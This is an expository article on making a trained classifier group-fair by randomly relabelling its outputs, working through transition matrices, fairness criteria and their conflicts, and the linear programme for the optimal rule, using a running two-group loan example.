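# Making a trained classifier group-fair by randomly relabelling its outputs: how the optimal rule is computed and when it is well defined

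## What it means to relabel a classifier's outputs

A classifier is a program that assigns each case one label from a fixed set. A bank might use one to sort loan applicants into people it expects to repay and people it expects to default. Group fairness is the requirement that some statistic of those labels, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, be equal across groups such as men and women. Classifiers trained only for accuracy often fail this requirement. Cruz and Hardt (2023) note in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that they generally have different error rates in different groups. One repair leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a much simpler step after it. This step takes the predicted label and the person's group and either keeps the label or replaces it, in some cases at random with a set probability.

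The method comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), who showed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* how to adjust any trained predictor to meet an error-rate criterion with the smallest loss such an adjustment allows. It has since become a standard tool, according to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026). AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, implements the method by solving a linear programme to find the probabilities with which to change output labels. A linear programme minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities.

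### The setting

Each person belongs to a group G and has a true label Y, which is 1 if the good outcome occurs (the applicant repays) and 0 if it doesn't. The base classifier, a trained model, gives the person a predicted label Ŷ. The decision maker can't alter the model but can replace its output with another label. The label after this step is the final label Ỹ.

A new applicant's true label is unknown when the decision is made, so the decision maker must design the relabelling from records of earlier people whose outcomes are known, or at least from good estimates of how often each combination of true label, predicted label and group occurs. Applying the relabelling requires only the predicted label and the group. The method in Putzel and Lee (2022), *Blackbox Post-Processing for Multiclass Fairness*, likewise has no access to the model's internal parameters.

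Researchers usually sort fairness methods into three kinds by where they intervene (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025, *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*). Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training objective or the model's architecture, and post-processing changes the predictions of a finished model. Relabelling is post-processing. Intervening during training can give the most useful classifier, since the training then takes the fairness criterion into account, but it requires the raw data and the training pipeline (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, the chapter *Classification* in their textbook on fairness). Many deployers have neither, for example because a vendor retrains the model on its own schedule or an interface returns predictions without showing how the model was built (Narla, 2026, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints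 Help and When They Harm*). Deployers who could change the model may still prefer not to, because modifying the data or the model may have legal implications or make the model harder to interpret (Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2025, *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*). The common objection to post-processing is that it openly uses group membership, treating two people with the same prediction differently because they belong to different groups.

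### The running example

Suppose a base classifier has labelled 2,000 people, 1,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. In group A, 500 people are truly positive.

| Group A | Predicted 1 | Predicted 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly 1 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Truly 0 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

In group B, 400 people are truly positive.

| Group B | Predicted 1 | Predicted 0 | Total |
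|---|---|---|---|
| Truly 1 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Truly 0 | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of truly positive people whom the classifier labels positive. It is 0.8 in group A (400 out of 500) and 0.5 in group B (200 out of 400). The false positive rate is the share of truly negative people whom the classifier labels positive. It is 0.2 in both groups (100 out of 500 in A and 120 out of 600 in B). A group's operating point is the pair (false positive rate, true positive rate), so group A starts at (0.2, 0.8) and group B at (0.2, 0.5).

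The classifier gives a positive label to 80% of the truly positive members of group A and 50% of those in group B. The selection rate, the share of a group that receives label 1, is 0.50 in group A and 0.32 in group B. Accuracy is 0.80 in group A and 0.68 in group B, with 200 and 320 errors respectively, for a total of 520.

A method of this kind uses only the eight counts in the inner cells of the two tables. *Classification* notes that, with two groups and two labels, eight such numbers are enough to determine whether a classifier meets any criterion that depends only on predictions, true labels and groups.

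### The relabelling rule and its transition matrices

A relabelling rule is a possibly random map from a predicted label and a group to a final label. Hardt and colleagues call the result a derived predictor. For any one group, the rule is just a table of probabilities, the group's transition matrix, with a row for each predicted label and a column for each final label. Every row sums to 1, because every person ends up with some label. Group B's matrix looks like this:

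| Group B | Final 1 | Final 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted 1 | b₁ | 1 − b₁ |
| Predicted 0 | b₀ | 1 − b₀ |

Here b₁ is the probability that a member of group B with predicted label 1 keeps it, and b₀ is the probability that a member with predicted label 0 is relabelled 1. Group A has a matrix of the same form with entries a₁ and a₀. These four probabilities define the whole rule, and setting a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₀ = b₀ = 0 leaves every label unchanged. Some papers, such as *Bias Mitigation Post-Processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (Lohia, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2018), instead use flip probabilities, one for each combination of group and predicted label. In group B, the flip probability is b₀ for a predicted 0 and 1 − b₁ for a predicted 1.

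The same idea works with more than two labels. With K labels, each group has a K-by-K matrix, and since each row must sum to 1, K(K − 1) of its entries are free. Three labels give six free entries per group.

The effect of a rule on a group's rates takes one line of arithmetic. Half of the truly positive people in group B have predicted label 1, and they end up positive with probability b₁. The other half have predicted label 0, and they end up positive with probability b₀. The same reasoning for truly negative people, and for group A, gives four equations:

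- New true positive rate in A = 0.8a₁ + 0.2a₀
- New false positive rate in A = 0.2a₁ + 0.8a₀
- New true positive rate in B = 0.5b₁ + 0.5b₀
- New false positive rate in B = 0.2b₁ + 0.8b₀

Each rate is linear in the unknown probabilities, so a linear programme can find the best ones. Putzel and Lee give the version for any number of labels. For each group, a table shows how often the base classifier predicts each label given each true label. Multiplying this table by the group's transition matrix gives the corresponding table for the final labels.

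Suppose b₁ = 1 and b₀ = 0.25 for group B, and group A's labels stay the same. Everyone in group B with a positive label keeps it, and each of the 680 people with a negative label has a 0.25 chance of getting a positive one. On average, 170 people change label, of whom 50 are truly positive and 120 truly negative. Whether this is an improvement depends on the criterion. Group B's selection rate rises from 0.32 to 0.49, almost level with group A's, and its true positive rate rises to 0.625. But its false positive rate doubles to 0.4, and its errors rise from 320 to 390. Its accuracy falls to 0.61, which widens the accuracy gap between the groups from 12 points to 19.

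### The independence assumption

That calculation used the same b₀ for truly positive and truly negative people. This relies on the method's key assumption that, given the predicted label and the group, the probabilities of the final label don't depend on the true label or anything else in the person's file. Putzel and Lee write this assumption as a conditional independence between the final label and the true label. Pichler and colleagues write it into the joint distribution of all the variables, where the final label appears in only one factor, its probability given the predicted label and the group.

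The assumption holds by construction if a computer draws the random numbers without using the applicant's file. It fails if a loan officer reads the 680 rejected files in group B and picks 170 to approve. Depending on the officer's judgment, more or fewer than 50 of those 170 people might repay, and we can't predict which from the eight counts.

So the assumption makes the effect of a rule computable, and it also limits how good a rule can be. Of the people in group B with predicted label 0, only 200 out of 680 are truly positive, about 29%. Any random batch of them has that same share on average, so moving people up is wrong more often than right. The other three cells are no better. A negative label in group A is correct 80% of the time and so is a positive one, while a positive label in group B is correct 62.5% of the time. Any change to any label in this example therefore adds errors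 on average. (A base classifier that was wrong more than half the time for some combination of label and group would be different, because flipping those labels would help.)

Some methods are more selective about whose labels they change. Lohia and colleagues observe that a criterion on selection rates does not depend on which individuals' labels change, as long as the numbers are the same. Their method therefore relabels people in the disadvantaged group whose prediction would probably change if only their protected attribute changed. This requires each person's features, so the method falls outside the setting here.

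### Why the rule needs randomness

Flipping coins over people's loans is not an obviously attractive idea, and one might hope to do without it. A rule without chance has only four options within a group: keep the labels, swap them, give everyone 1 or give everyone 0. In the running example they lead to these results:

| Option | A: operating point | A: selection rate | A: accuracy | B: operating point | B: selection rate | B: accuracy |
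|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.50 | 0.80 | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Swap | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.20 | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| All 1 | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| All 0 | (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.50 | (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Choosing one option for each group gives sixteen rules. Only two of them, accepting all 2,000 people and rejecting them all, give the groups exactly equal selection rates. Those two are also the only rules that give exactly equal operating points, and no rule gives equal accuracies. A decision maker who wants exactly equal selection rates without randomising must therefore make 900 errors by rejecting everyone or 1,100 by accepting everyone, up from 520.

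Randomizing between these options makes the points between them reachable too. *Classification* illustrates this with two useless classifiers, one that accepts everyone and one that accepts no one. If we choose between them at random for each person, using the first with probability p, the true and false positive rates both equal p, so the mixture lies on the straight line between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any other pair of classifiers works the same way, and mixing all four options fills in the convex hull of their operating points, the smallest convex shape that contains them. Hardt and colleagues prove that relabelling can reach every point in this shape and no others.

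In the running example, the shape for each group is a parallelogram. Its area equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so relabelling can reach 60% of all conceivable operating points in group A and 30% in group B. If the two rates are equal, the classifier is no better than guessing and the parallelogram collapses to the diagonal.

Randomising can also improve the accuracy of fair rules that use more than labels. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives an example of a small population with two groups and one two-valued feature, where the classifier can use both the feature and the group. The only deterministic classifiers with equal selection rates are again the two constant ones, and each is wrong half the time. A randomised classifier with equal selection rates is wrong only three eighths of the time.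 It accepts members of one group who have the first feature value with probability one half, accepts all members of the other group who have that value, and rejects everyone else. Without the fairness constraint, randomising would not help, because no randomised classifier is more accurate than the best deterministic one.

Putzel and Lee warn that the fairness guarantee holds only if the decision maker samples from the computed probabilities instead of giving each person the more likely label. In the illustration above, a person in group B with predicted label 0 is relabelled 1 with probability 0.25. The more likely label is still 0, so rounding would restore the original predictions and the original gap. With sampling, the same person may get different answers on different days. Narla saw this with ThresholdOptimizer, a post-processing tool in the Fairlearn toolkit, whose outputs varied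 between otherwise identical runs. Passing a random seed to every prediction call fixed the problem.

Among the rules that satisfy a chosen criterion, the natural choice is the one with the fewest expected errors. Several rules may tie, which makes "the optimal rule" ambiguous, and the choice between them can matter to the people being classified. Under equal accuracy, for instance, two of the best rules for the running example each make 320 errors in group A, matching group B, but one selects 300 people from group A and the other selects 700.

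## Choosing the fairness criterion and writing it as an equation

The best relabelling rule depends on what the decision maker wants to equalise across groups. The usual choices are the share of people who get each label, the share of people with a given true label who get it, and the share whose label is correct. Each can be written as a linear equation in the entries of the transition matrices. The table gives the equations for the running example, where a₁, a₀, b₁ and b₀ are again the chances of a positive final label for each group and predicted label.

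| Criterion | Formula | Linear equation |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Pr(Ỹ = 1, given A) = Pr(Ỹ = 1, given B) | 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₀ = 0.32b₁ + 0.68b₀ |
| Equal opportunity | Pr(Ỹ = 1, given Y = 1 and A) = Pr(Ỹ = 1, given Y = 1 and B) | 0.8a₁ + 0.2a₀ = 0.5b₁ + 0.5b₀ |
| Equalised odds | As for equal opportunity, and also with Y = 0 | 0.8a₁ + 0.2a₀ = 0.5b₁ + 0.5b₀ and 0.2a₁ + 0.8a₀ = 0.2b₁ + 0.8b₀ |
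| Accuracy equality | Pr(Ỹ = Y, given A) = Pr(Ỹ = Y, given B) | 0.5 + 0.3a₁ − 0.3a₀ = 0.6 + 0.08b₁ − 0.28b₀ |

The coefficients in the accuracy equation come from counting correct decisions. A rule that rejects everyone is correct for half of group A. Approving the 500 members of A with predicted label 1 makes 400 more decisions right and 100 more wrong, which raises the group's accuracy by 0.3. Approving the other 500 lowers it by 0.3. The same arithmetic gives group B's coefficients. Leaving every label unchanged violates all four criteria.

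### Statistical parity

Statistical parity requires the final label to be independent of the group. A lender that satisfies it approves men and women at the same rate, regardless of their repayment rates.

Nobody needs to know who repaid in order to check it, and that explains much of its use in practice. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove that it is equivalent to a test Dutch investigators already apply, which asks whether a group's share of the people selected matches its share of the population. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights calls for this test when an organisation uses profiling to pick people for closer investigation. (Finding the most accurate rule that satisfies parity still takes true labels, since without them there are no errors to count.)

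Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to parity, both of which they trace to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and co-authors. The first is that parity doesn't ensure fairness. A lender can choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen without ill will whenever the lender has little training data on one group. Relabelling has a similar effect, because raising group B's selection rate means approving randomly chosen members with predicted label 0, only 29% of whom repay.

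The other objection is that parity can forbid a perfect classifier. In the running example, a perfect classifier would approve 500 people in group A and 400 in group B, so closing the gap takes at least 100 wrong decisions. Such errors can be very harmful in criminal justice. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, point out that a court might lock up women who pose no danger in order to release men and women at the same rate.

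Both objections assume that the recorded labels are accurate. A bank can observe whether a loan was repaid, but a "true" label in hiring data may only record a manager's decision, and Bargh and colleagues advise caution with any criterion that relies on such labels. Suppose that, in the running example, managers had wrongly marked down 100 capable members of group B, all with predicted label 0. Then 500 members of B are really positive, the same number as in A, and a perfect classifier would satisfy parity after all. Group B's real true positive rate is 0.4 rather than the recorded 0.5, so a rule that equalises the recorded rates will generally leave the real ones unequal.

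Mild bias of this kind is hard to spot from a classifier's overall performance. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments that flipped positive labels in the disadvantaged group. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, flipping a fifth of them changed a logistic regression's balanced accuracy (the average of its true positive and true negative rates) by only 0.01. Flipping all of them reduced it from 0.67 to 0.55.

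So the case for parity is strongest when the labels are missing or suspect, and weakest when they record real outcomes that differ between the groups.

### Equalised odds and equal opportunity

Under equalised odds, the final label may depend on the group, but only through the true label. With two labels, this means the groups have the same operating point.

A perfect classifier always satisfies equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues also like the incentives the criterion creates. If a lender's model predicts badly for one group, the lender can't let the errors fall only on that group. It has to accept worse decisions overall until it collects data that improve its predictions for everyone.

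Until then, someone is worse off, and it may not be only the lender. Relabelling can't move group B above its parallelogram of reachable points, so one way to equalise the odds is to bring group A down to B's operating point, (0.2, 0.5). This takes loans away from an average of 150 members of A who would have repaid, and gives nothing to anyone in B.

Equal opportunity drops equalised odds' condition on false positives. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, but the chance can differ between groups for people who would default. With fewer constraints, the best rule is at least as accurate as under equalised odds, and often more accurate. Equal opportunity is also used more often. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) counts 90 uses of it, compared with 52 of equalised odds and 29 of the difference in accuracy. For a dataset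 with many labels, *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) enforces only equal true positive rates, because most of the disparity was in those rates and this saved computation.

The weaker criterion permits some odd rules. One such rule keeps group A's labels and group B's positive labels, and approves each member of B with predicted label 0 with probability 0.6. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.8. But group B's false positive rate is 0.68, so 408 of its 600 defaulters get loans, compared with 100 of 500 in group A. If people are harmed by loans they can't repay, this rule hardly benefits group B.

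### Accuracy equality

Accuracy equality requires only that labels be correct equally often in each group. It gives false positives and false negatives the same weight, and Berk and colleagues say this is why it isn't commonly used. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a hiring example that meets the criterion, with 5 of 8 decisions correct for women and 5 of 8 for men. But all the errors for women are rejections of good candidates and all the errors for men are acceptances of bad ones, which few people would call equal treatment.

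The criterion makes more sense when the two errors are about equally harmful, as they can be in some medical decisions. When one is worse, Berk and colleagues suggest adding weights, which keeps the criterion linear. For example, a true positive could count as twice as desirable as a true negative.

Requiring equal accuracy can also level down. In the running example, no relabelling raises group B's accuracy above 0.68, so group A's accuracy has to fall from 0.80 to 0.68 or lower. This adds at least 120 errors in group A without reducing the number in group B.

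### The general form, and why precision doesn't fit it

With any number of groups and labels, write t_g(k, j) for the probability that a person in group g with predicted label k gets final label j. The three kinds of rate are then:

- Pr(Ỹ = j | G = g) = Σₖ Pr(Ŷ = k | G = g) · t_g(k, j)
- Pr(Ỹ = j | Y = i, G = g) = Σₖ Pr(Ŷ = k | Y = i, G = g) · t_g(k, j)
- Pr(Ỹ = Y | G = g) = Σₖ Σⱼ Pr(Y = j, Ŷ = k | G = g) · t_g(k, j)

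The base classifier and the population fix everything on the right except t_g, so setting a rate equal across groups gives a linear equation.

The number of equations matters because each one leaves less freedom in choosing the relabelling rule. Suppose there are G groups and K labels. Matching every group to a reference group takes G − 1 equations for each rate. Statistical parity involves K selection rates per group, but they sum to 1, so only K − 1 need matching, and the total is (G − 1)(K − 1) equations. Equalised odds repeats this for each of the K true labels, giving (G − 1)K(K − 1). Accuracy is a single number per group, so equal accuracy needs G − 1.

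| | Free entries | Parity | Equalised odds | Accuracy equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups, 2 labels | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 groups, 3 labels | 12 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 groups, 5 labels | 60 | 8 | 40 | 2 |

Equalised odds always leaves K(K − 1) free entries, exactly as many as a single group has. Once one group's final rates are fixed, all the others have to match them. (The count assumes that the base classifier carries some information. If its two labels are no better than guessing in both groups, the two equations for equalised odds become the same equation.)

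Precision is the share of people labelled positive who are truly positive. Equal precision, also called predictive parity, is an attractive criterion, since it makes an approval mean the same thing in every group. But precision conditions on the final label, and the rule itself changes who has that label. The unknowns end up in the denominator. In the running example the criterion is

(0.4a₁ + 0.1a₀) / (0.5a₁ + 0.5a₀) = (0.2b₁ + 0.2b₀) / (0.32b₁ + 0.68b₀).

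Multiplying out the fractions leaves products such as a₁b₁, so the equation isn't linear. Jiang and Dobriban write all these criteria in one form, a ratio of two linear functions of a group's true and false positive rates. The denominator is 1 for parity, odds and accuracy, and the selection rate for precision.

The failure of linearity has a concrete consequence. If two rules satisfy a set of linear equations, then so does the rule that tosses a coin between them for each person. Precision lacks this property:

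| Rule | Group A: selected, of whom repay | Group B: selected, of whom repay | Precision in A | Precision in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ = 1, a₀ = 7/17, b₁ = 1, b₀ = 0 | 706, 441 | 320, 200 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| a₁ = a₀ = 0.1, b₁ = 1, b₀ = 2/7 | 100, 50 | 514, 257 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Coin toss between the two | 403, 246 | 417, 229 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The mixture's precision is an average of the rules' precisions, weighted by the number of people each rule selects, and those numbers differ between the groups. Fixing the common precision in advance makes the constraint linear again, and some methods for scores do this.

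### Tolerance

Exact equality is often more than a decision maker wants. A tolerance ε allows the groups' rates to differ by up to ε, and exact equality is the case ε = 0. The problem stays linear, because a limit on an absolute difference is just two linear inequalities. Parity within five percentage points, for instance, is

−0.05 ≤ 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₀ − 0.32b₁ − 0.68b₀ ≤ 0.05.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of groups. Ten groups make 45 pairs, which require 90 inequalities for each rate. Jiang and Dobriban instead add one unknown central value and require every group's rate to be within ε/2 of it, which is equivalent and needs only 20 inequalities.

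Equalised odds needs separate limits on the gap between groups in false positive rates and the gap in true positive rates. A popular summary, the average odds difference, is the mean of these two gaps, so it can be zero when both are large and have opposite signs.

Some tolerances are ratios. Narla notes that under the four-fifths rule from US employment law, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. The base classifier fails this test, since 0.32/0.50 is 64%. The ratio constraint is also linear, because if A is the favoured group, B's selection rate must be at least 0.8 times A's.

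Putzel and Lee tried tolerances from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on four real datasets. On three of them, performance improved roughly in proportion to the allowed gap. At zero tolerance, equalised odds reduced performance the most.

### Criteria for more than two labels

With three or more labels, a classifier can make several kinds of mistake, and equalised odds can constrain them more or less strictly. Putzel and Lee define three versions.

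Term-by-term equality of odds requires the probability of each final label, given each true label, to be the same in every group. Putzel and Lee give the example of a model that predicts when a released prisoner will reoffend, with the possible labels being one year, two years, three years or never. Predicting three years when the true label is one year is much worse than predicting three when it is two, so the rate of each kind of mistake matters.

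Classwise equality of odds looks at each label c separately. It equalises how often people who are truly c get label c, and how often people who are not truly c get it. A group can then have more of one kind of mistake if it has less of another. (The definition in the main text of the paper conditions on the final label being wrong, which depends on the rule and isn't linear. The version in the appendix conditions on the true label not being c, and this is the one a linear programme can use.)

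Multiclass equality of opportunity keeps only the requirement on correct labels. Putzel and Lee suggest it for cases where every outcome is good, such as sorting admitted students into regular admission, admission with a scholarship and an honours programme.

With two labels, all three versions reduce to ordinary equalised odds, so "multiclass equality of opportunity" is then stricter than the equal opportunity of Hardt and colleagues, despite its similar name. With three or more labels, term-by-term equality doesn't guarantee classwise equality, because the rate at which people who are not c get label c is an average over the other true labels, and the groups can have different mixes of those labels.

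Statistical parity extends directly to more than two labels by requiring that every group receive each final label at the same rate. It also reduced accuracy the least in Putzel and Lee's experiments on synthetic data with three labels and three groups, where the relative change in accuracy was on average about 24 percentage points better than under classwise equality of odds.

### Equal average happiness

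All of these criteria count labels, but a label may not capture what people care about. Pichler and colleagues propose a general form in which the decision maker chooses a "happiness" function η. This function assigns each person a number that may depend on the final label, the true label, the group and anything else recorded about that person. A rule is ε-fair if average happiness differs between the groups by at most ε.

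The constraint is linear for any choice of η. Average happiness in group g is Σₖ Σⱼ ξ_g(k, j) · t_g(k, j), where ξ_g(k, j) is the share of the group with predicted label k, multiplied by the average happiness those people would have if all of them got final label j. Records of past people are enough to estimate these coefficients if the records contain every feature η uses. The eight counts of the running example are therefore no longer enough, but applying the rule still requires only the predicted label and the group.

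The standard criteria are special cases:

- For accuracy equality, η is 1 if the final label is correct and 0 otherwise.
- For statistical parity, η is a list with one entry per label, and the entry for the label a person receives is 1. The groups must match on every entry.
- For equalised odds, η has an entry for each pair of true and final labels. A person's own pair gets 1 divided by the share of their group with that true label, and the division turns a share of the whole group into a share of the people with that label.

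To show what the standard criteria can miss, Pichler and colleagues built a synthetic loan dataset. Incomes average $50,000, and the base loan amount averages $500,000. An application deserves approval if the base amount is at most ten times the applicant's income, which is true for half of each group. One group requests the base amount and the other requests $50,000 more, but the extra doesn't affect whether an application deserves approval. When half of each group is approved, the second group gets about $25,000 more per applicant.

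A random forest, a standard kind of classifier, had an accuracy of 83.3% before its outputs were relabelled under several criteria. Accuracy equality left the funding gap unchanged at best, while statistical parity and equalised odds widened it. Exact equalised odds gave an accuracy of about 79.5% and a gap of $25,384. Defining η as the amount of money approved reduced the gap to zero and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

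This is unsurprising, because if one group asks for 10% more per loan, equal funding requires about 10% more approvals in the other group, which statistical parity forbids. Pichler and colleagues rightly call the scenario contrived, since they put the gap in a quantity that the other criteria ignore. It proves that satisfying a standard criterion can leave a large inequality in place, but it doesn't show how often this happens. In their test on census income data, with a function that rewards high predicted income and short working hours, statistical parity did about as well as their own method.

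The framework also makes the choice of η the hard question. Equal funding gives people who ask for more a lower chance of approval, and an applicant from the group with larger requests might reasonably call that unfair.

### Which criteria conflict

Whether a relabelled classifier can satisfy several criteria at once depends mostly on the base rates, the share of each group that is truly positive. In the running example, these are 0.5 and 0.4. If p is a group's base rate, and T and F are its true and false positive rates after relabelling, then the group's selection rate is pT + (1 − p)F and its accuracy is pT + (1 − p)(1 − F).

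**Statistical parity and equalised odds.** Equalised odds gives both groups the same true positive rate T and false positive rate F. Their selection rates then differ by (p_A − p_B)(T − F), which statistical parity requires to be zero. If the base rates p_A and p_B differ, T must equal F. Truly positive and truly negative people then have the same chance of approval, so the final labels carry no information about who is truly positive.

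Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with mortgages. Of 6,000 experienced workers, a third repay on time, and of 2,000 young workers, a tenth do. A classifier with a true positive rate T = 0.7 and a false positive rate F = 0.3 in both groups selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. Selecting 30% of each group while keeping T at 0.7 requires false positive rates of 0.10 for experienced workers and 0.26 for young ones. The only way to select 30% of each group with equal T and equal F is to select at random with respect to repayment. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking for different base rates before enforcing parity or drawing strong conclusions from a lack of it.

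Approximate versions of the two criteria get along much better. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, start from an identity that holds for any classifier. The gap in selection rates equals p_A times the gap in true positive rates, plus 1 − p_A times the gap in false positive rates, plus the base-rate gap times T − F in group B. For the base classifier in the running example, this is

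0.18 = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3.

So 15 of the 18 points come from the classifier's lower true positive rate in group B and only 3 from the base rates. Matsui Smola and Smola use the identity to show that, in each group, |T − F| is at most the sum of the selection gap and the larger error-rate gap, divided by the base-rate gap. Keeping T − F at 0.3 therefore requires that sum to be at least 0.03. Bringing group A down to B's operating point meets this minimum exactly, with equal error rates and selection rates of 0.35 and 0.32. A three-point tolerance on parity therefore avoids the impossibility here, but a wider base-rate gap would require a larger tolerance.

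Weaker combinations of criteria can hold exactly. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) examines seven criteria and finds twelve compatible sets, seven pairs and five triples, to which none of the other criteria can be added. For example, parity is compatible with equal opportunity, as in the mortgage case with unequal false positive rates. In the running example, parity and accuracy equality both hold if the rule leaves group B's labels unchanged, keeps 62% of group A's positive labels and turns 2% of its negative labels positive. Both groups then have 320 approvals and an accuracy of 0.68.

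**Equalised odds and accuracy equality.** With the same T and F in both groups, the gap in accuracy is (p_A − p_B)(T + F − 1). If the base rates differ, equal accuracy requires T = 1 − F, so the rule must be right equally often about truly positive and truly negative people. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) also covers this conflict between the two criteria. Unlike T = F, this condition allows informative labels, but it can add many errors. In the running example, the best rule that meets it has T = 0.615 and F = 0.385 in both groups and makes about 769 errors, compared with 520 for the base classifier.

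Equalised odds does not guarantee equal accuracy when base rates differ, although *Machine learning fairness notions* states as a proposition that it always does. With T = 0.8 and F = 0.4 in both groups, accuracy in the running example would be 0.70 in group A and 0.68 in group B. The mistake is easy to make because some natural examples satisfy T = 1 − F, in which case accuracy equals T whatever the base rate. In Berk and colleagues' made-up parole tables, for example, the classifier correctly classifies 60% of the people who fail on parole and 60% of those who succeed, for both men and women, so its accuracy is 60% in both groups even though their base rates are far apart.

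When base rates differ between groups, a classifier can satisfy parity, equalised odds and accuracy equality together only if its true positive rate T and false positive rate F satisfy both T = F and T = 1 − F. Both rates must then be 0.5, which is equivalent to deciding every case by a fair coin toss.

**Equalised odds and equal precision.** Precision is pT / (pT + (1 − p)F). Equalised odds requires T and F to be the same in both groups, so if neither is zero, the group with the higher base rate p has the higher precision. In the parole tables, a prediction of failure is correct for 60% of the women and 75% of the men. A classifier with some true positives and no false positives would have equal precision in both groups, but in the running example the only relabelling rule with F = 0 rejects everyone.

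In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty avoid this conflict by letting the base rates change. In their model, people choose whether to comply with a requirement, such as a tax rule. Each person complies if their cost of doing so is at most r(T − F), where r is the value of a favourable decision. The institution first uses randomised post-processing to equalise T and F across groups. It then sets a different r for each group so that the same share of each complies, which makes the base rates equal and therefore the precision equal too.

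The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for different groups. If one group always faces higher costs, no common value of r will work. The method also applies only where people can still change their behaviour in response, so it is no use for medical diagnoses or past crimes.

Equalising base rates in the data alone is no substitute for this. Narla cites a 2026 study by Sariola and co-authors that resampled hiring data to equalise base rates. This seemed to achieve parity on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

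Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups differ at all in the distribution of their features, a classifier can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still fail some further one. They treat the difference between the groups as a vector and each criterion as a direction. A criterion holds when its direction is at right angles to the difference, so a criterion that points along the difference always fails. This result matters less for relabelling, because with two labels, one equation for parity fixes the entire distribution of final labels in each group, so no difference in that distribution can remain. The criteria that can still fail involve people's features, such as whether approved applicants in the two groups have similar incomes, and a rule that uses only a label and a group can't target those.

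## Solving for the best relabelling rule

The fairness criteria and the expected number of errors are both linear in the entries of the transition matrices, so finding the most accurate rule that meets a criterion is a linear programme. In the running example it has four unknowns, few enough to solve by hand.

### The linear programme

The unknowns are the probabilities t_g(k, j) that a person in group g with predicted label k gets final label j. The programme is:

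- minimise Σ_g Σₖ Σⱼ c_g(k, j) · t_g(k, j)
- subject to t_g(k, j) ≥ 0 for every group and pair of labels,
- Σⱼ t_g(k, j) = 1 for every group g and predicted label k, so that each row sums to 1,
- and the equations of the chosen criterion, or a pair of inequalities for each equation if there is a tolerance.

The coefficient c_g(k, j) is the expected cost of giving label j to everyone in group g with predicted label k. If ℓ(j, i) is the cost of giving label j to a person whose true label is i, then

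c_g(k, j) = Σᵢ ℓ(j, i) · Pr(G = g, Y = i, Ŷ = k).

To count errors, set ℓ to 0 when the two labels match and to 1 when they don't.

To see why the total is linear, take the 680 people in group B with predicted label 0. Of these, 200 are truly positive and 480 are not. If each of them gets a positive label with probability b₀, the expected number of errors is 480b₀ + 200(1 − b₀), or 200 + 280b₀. The independence assumption is what puts the same b₀ in both terms. The other three cells work the same way:

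| Cell | Truly 1 | Truly 0 | Expected errors | Errors added per changed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, predicted 1 | 400 | 100 | 400 − 300a₁ | 0.60 |
| A, predicted 0 | 100 | 400 | 100 + 300a₀ | 0.60 |
| B, predicted 1 | 200 | 120 | 200 − 80b₁ | 0.25 |
| B, predicted 0 | 200 | 480 | 200 + 280b₀ | 0.41 |

Adding the four cells gives the function to minimise:

900 − 300a₁ + 300a₀ − 80b₁ + 280b₀.

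With every label unchanged (a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₀ = b₀ = 0), this is 520, as it should be. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, write out the same programme for two groups and two labels. Their coefficient for each probability is the share of the population that is in the cell and truly negative, minus the share that is in the cell and truly positive. (Hardt and colleagues also prove that the loss is linear, but one step of their printed proof is valid only if every label has the same chance of being changed. The claim itself is correct.)

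The last column of the table shows how much accuracy is lost by flipping the labels in each cell, calculated as the share of correct labels minus the share of wrong ones. None of these values is negative, so without a fairness constraint the best rule leaves every label alone. With a constraint, the programme finds the changes that close the gap with the smallest loss of accuracy.

### Class frequencies in the loss

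The loss can also be written in terms of the groups' rates. Jiang and Dobriban give the general formula, which weights each group's two error rates by the number of people they apply to. With T for the true positive rate and F for the false positive rate, the expected number of errors in the running example is

500(1 − T_A) + 500F_A + 400(1 − T_B) + 600F_B.

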